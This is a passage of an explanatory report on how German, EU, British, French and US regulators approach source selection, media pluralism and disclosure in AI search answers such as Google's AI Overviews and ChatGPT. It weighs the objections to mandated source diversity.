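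ZAK treats the text of an AI answer as the company's own content but applies the rules for intermediaries to the "sources" and "further information" attached to it, as Unternehmen-Heute's *Medienaufsicht* reports. Oster and Busch think a company acts as an intermediary when it offers links as further reading, which they consider the usual case. In their view, a link that supports a specific statement is part of the company's own text, like a reference in an essay, and the ban on discrimination doesn't cover the choice of that link. AI companies might therefore escape the ban if they linked every claim to the exact passage behind it, as Aral and colleagues want.

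Oster and Busch propose that the states create a new category for AI search, partly because it fits the existing ones so badly. AI search providers would have to name and link their sources, and could not discriminate against journalism when generating answers. They would also have to make especially trustworthy providers, such as public broadcasters, easy to find.

### The European Union, Britain, France and the United States

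The EU's Digital Services Act treats harm to media pluralism as a systemic risk. Search engines and platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess whether their services endanger pluralism or public debate, and reduce any risk they find. Each company assesses its own services and proposes the remedy, under the European Commission's supervision. The Act sets no minimum number of sources and no reference point for what counts as a fair range.

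Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers AI answers. It applies to services that pass on other people's information, and Oster and Busch argue that an AI answer is normally the company's own content. But the Act's definition of a search engine allows results "in any format". Lawmakers also adopted the Act in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so they had no reason to mention chatbots. Oster and Busch cite press reports that the Commission was considering whether to designate ChatGPT as a very large search engine. They want lawmakers to settle the matter but see no opportunity before a review of the Act planned for 2027.

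It is also unclear which authorities may regulate. When the German proceedings began, Google disputed the media authorities' jurisdiction and said it belonged to the Commission and an Irish authority instead.

Competition regulators have concentrated on letting publishers opt out of AI search features. In June 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority required Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI summaries (Library Learning Space, 2026). Google planned to test the option with selected British publishers and later offer it worldwide, according to *Denn das ist alles nur geklaut …* (Bretschneider, 2026). In November, Turkey's competition authority ordered Google to let publishers opt out of both AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to *Türkei* (Seyfferth, 2026).

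An opt-out gives publishers some control, but each publisher that uses it leaves the assistant with fewer sources. The opt-out is also most valuable to large brands because, as Bretschneider points out, they can afford to build direct contact with readers, while regional and specialist outlets depend on search to reach them.

Arcep, France's regulator for telecoms, post and newspaper distribution, suggests in *Generative AI* (January 2026) that the country's rules for digital newsstands could inspire rules for AI services. Digital newsstands in France must meet publishers' requests to carry political and general news titles, on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Under a similar rule for AI services, a newspaper could insist on being available to an assistant, but probably not on being cited. Arcep's recommendations are not binding.

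The US federal government has set rules for the language models it buys. An executive order of 23 July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires agencies to buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The White House budget office followed in December 2025 with instructions for contracts. The order applies only to models that agencies buy, and it concerns what a model says, regardless of which publishers it cites. But a company that prefers to maintain one model might apply the government's idea of neutrality to all its customers. That idea is contested, since the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the ideological dogmas that models should not favour.

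### Objections to mandated diversity

A duty to promote trustworthy sources gives the state the most influence of all these ideas. A motion in the Bayerischer Landtag, Bavaria's parliament, argues that the state may not decide, openly or covertly, which media are "reliable" and therefore more visible. If it did, the motion warns, the state would be steering the flow of information instead of guaranteeing free communication.

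Such a duty could be a problem even if the favoured outlets are good. Assistants already cite some public broadcasters heavily, so favouring them could increase source concentration. Politicians also sit on the supervisory bodies of Germany's public broadcasters, which makes it awkward for the states to order companies to promote these outlets.

Regulators reply that they are not the government. The Landesanstalt für Medien NRW, one of the fourteen German authorities, describes them all as independent of the state, but a later parliament could change the laws that protect that independence. A government hostile to critical journalism could make far more use of a list of preferred outlets than of a rule that makes companies publish their ranking criteria.

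Companies can also object that mandated diversity interferes with their own freedom of speech. German courts and regulators may have strengthened this argument. In May 2026, a Munich court held Google liable for false claims in an AI Overview. The judges reasoned that Google creates new statements when its AI summarises and evaluates results in its own words, according to the broadcaster DW. Google said it would appeal. If an AI answer is the company's own statement, the company is responsible for its mistakes, but a law about which sources the answer must include looks more like a law about whom a newspaper must quote. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the US Supreme Court struck down a comparable Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from political candidates they had criticised.

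European law may allow more state restriction. Oster and Busch think that companies' freedom of communication covers AI search, but that the state can restrict it proportionately for purposes such as preventing one-sided power over public opinion. They expect the protection to be weaker the less a text reflects a human decision. No top court has yet ruled on the limits.

Mandates can also lead companies to avoid a subject. Under the "fairness doctrine", American broadcasters had to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views on them. The communications regulator abandoned the rule in 1987, partly because it concluded that stations were avoiding such issues to stay out of trouble. An AI company could similarly comply with a quota on its political answers by refusing to answer political questions.

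Supporters of regulation reply that companies already make these choices, and that nobody outside can see how. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, for example, reports that in September 2025 the organisation easily got AI Overviews about the German government, several of which wrongly said Olaf Scholz was still chancellor. AlgorithmWatch got fewer overviews on political topics after it and others complained to the German regulator. It doesn't know whether Google was responding to the complaint.

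The reply shows that companies decide when there is no regulation, but not that a government would decide better. It is therefore a good argument for making companies reveal how they select sources, but a much weaker one for telling them which sources to select.

### Disclosure, data access and user controls

Companies could publish statistics on the sources they cite. The quarterly figures that Aral and colleagues ask for would include the number of sources per answer, but that number doesn't measure concentration. A company could truthfully report nine sources per answer while one newspaper appeared in every answer about politics. More useful figures would give each publisher's share of citations by country and topic, and its share of the pages the model read.

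Nobody would have to agree on a fair range before using such figures. A local publisher could compare its share with its audience, and a researcher could compare the same figures with expert opinion. But spammers could also use the figures to find sites worth targeting. Outsiders would also need a way to verify the figures.

The think tank interface wants to start with competition law. Its entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Einfluss KI-basierter Suchzusammenfassungsfunktionen auf unser Informationsökosystem* (2026), proposes adding "nutrition labels" to AI summaries in the longer term. IPPR supports this idea too. A label can show a reader where one answer came from, but not that millions of other answers relied on the same newspaper.

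With access to a company's internal data, researchers could check its figures against the questions people ask, which audits with test questions can't do. Since October 2025, the Digital Services Act has allowed non-commercial research organisations to request such data to study systemic risks. AlgorithmWatch filed one of the first requests, asking how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many only read the AI Overview. Researchers could request data on citations in the same way.

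The process is slow, however. The rules took effect 20 months late, and a national regulator has to assess each request. The rules also apply only to services the Commission has designated as very large, so they would cover ChatGPT's data only if the Commission designated ChatGPT. AlgorithmWatch also doubts that the findings will lead to enforcement, because the EU has taken so long over other cases.

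User controls, such as Google's "Preferred Sources" feature, avoid the need for a common standard by letting people pick the outlets they want to see. The Decoder dismisses the feature as a fig leaf, because few people are likely to maintain a list and Google can point to the feature in court. Some people who do maintain a list will pick only outlets they already agree with, which is their right but won't widen what they read. Everyone else keeps the default, so the company's own choice of sources still matters most.

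Choosing a ready-made list of sources would take users less effort than building their own. A library association, a trade union or a local newspaper could each maintain a list, and users could switch between them. The company would still have to decide whose lists to offer and which one new users start with.
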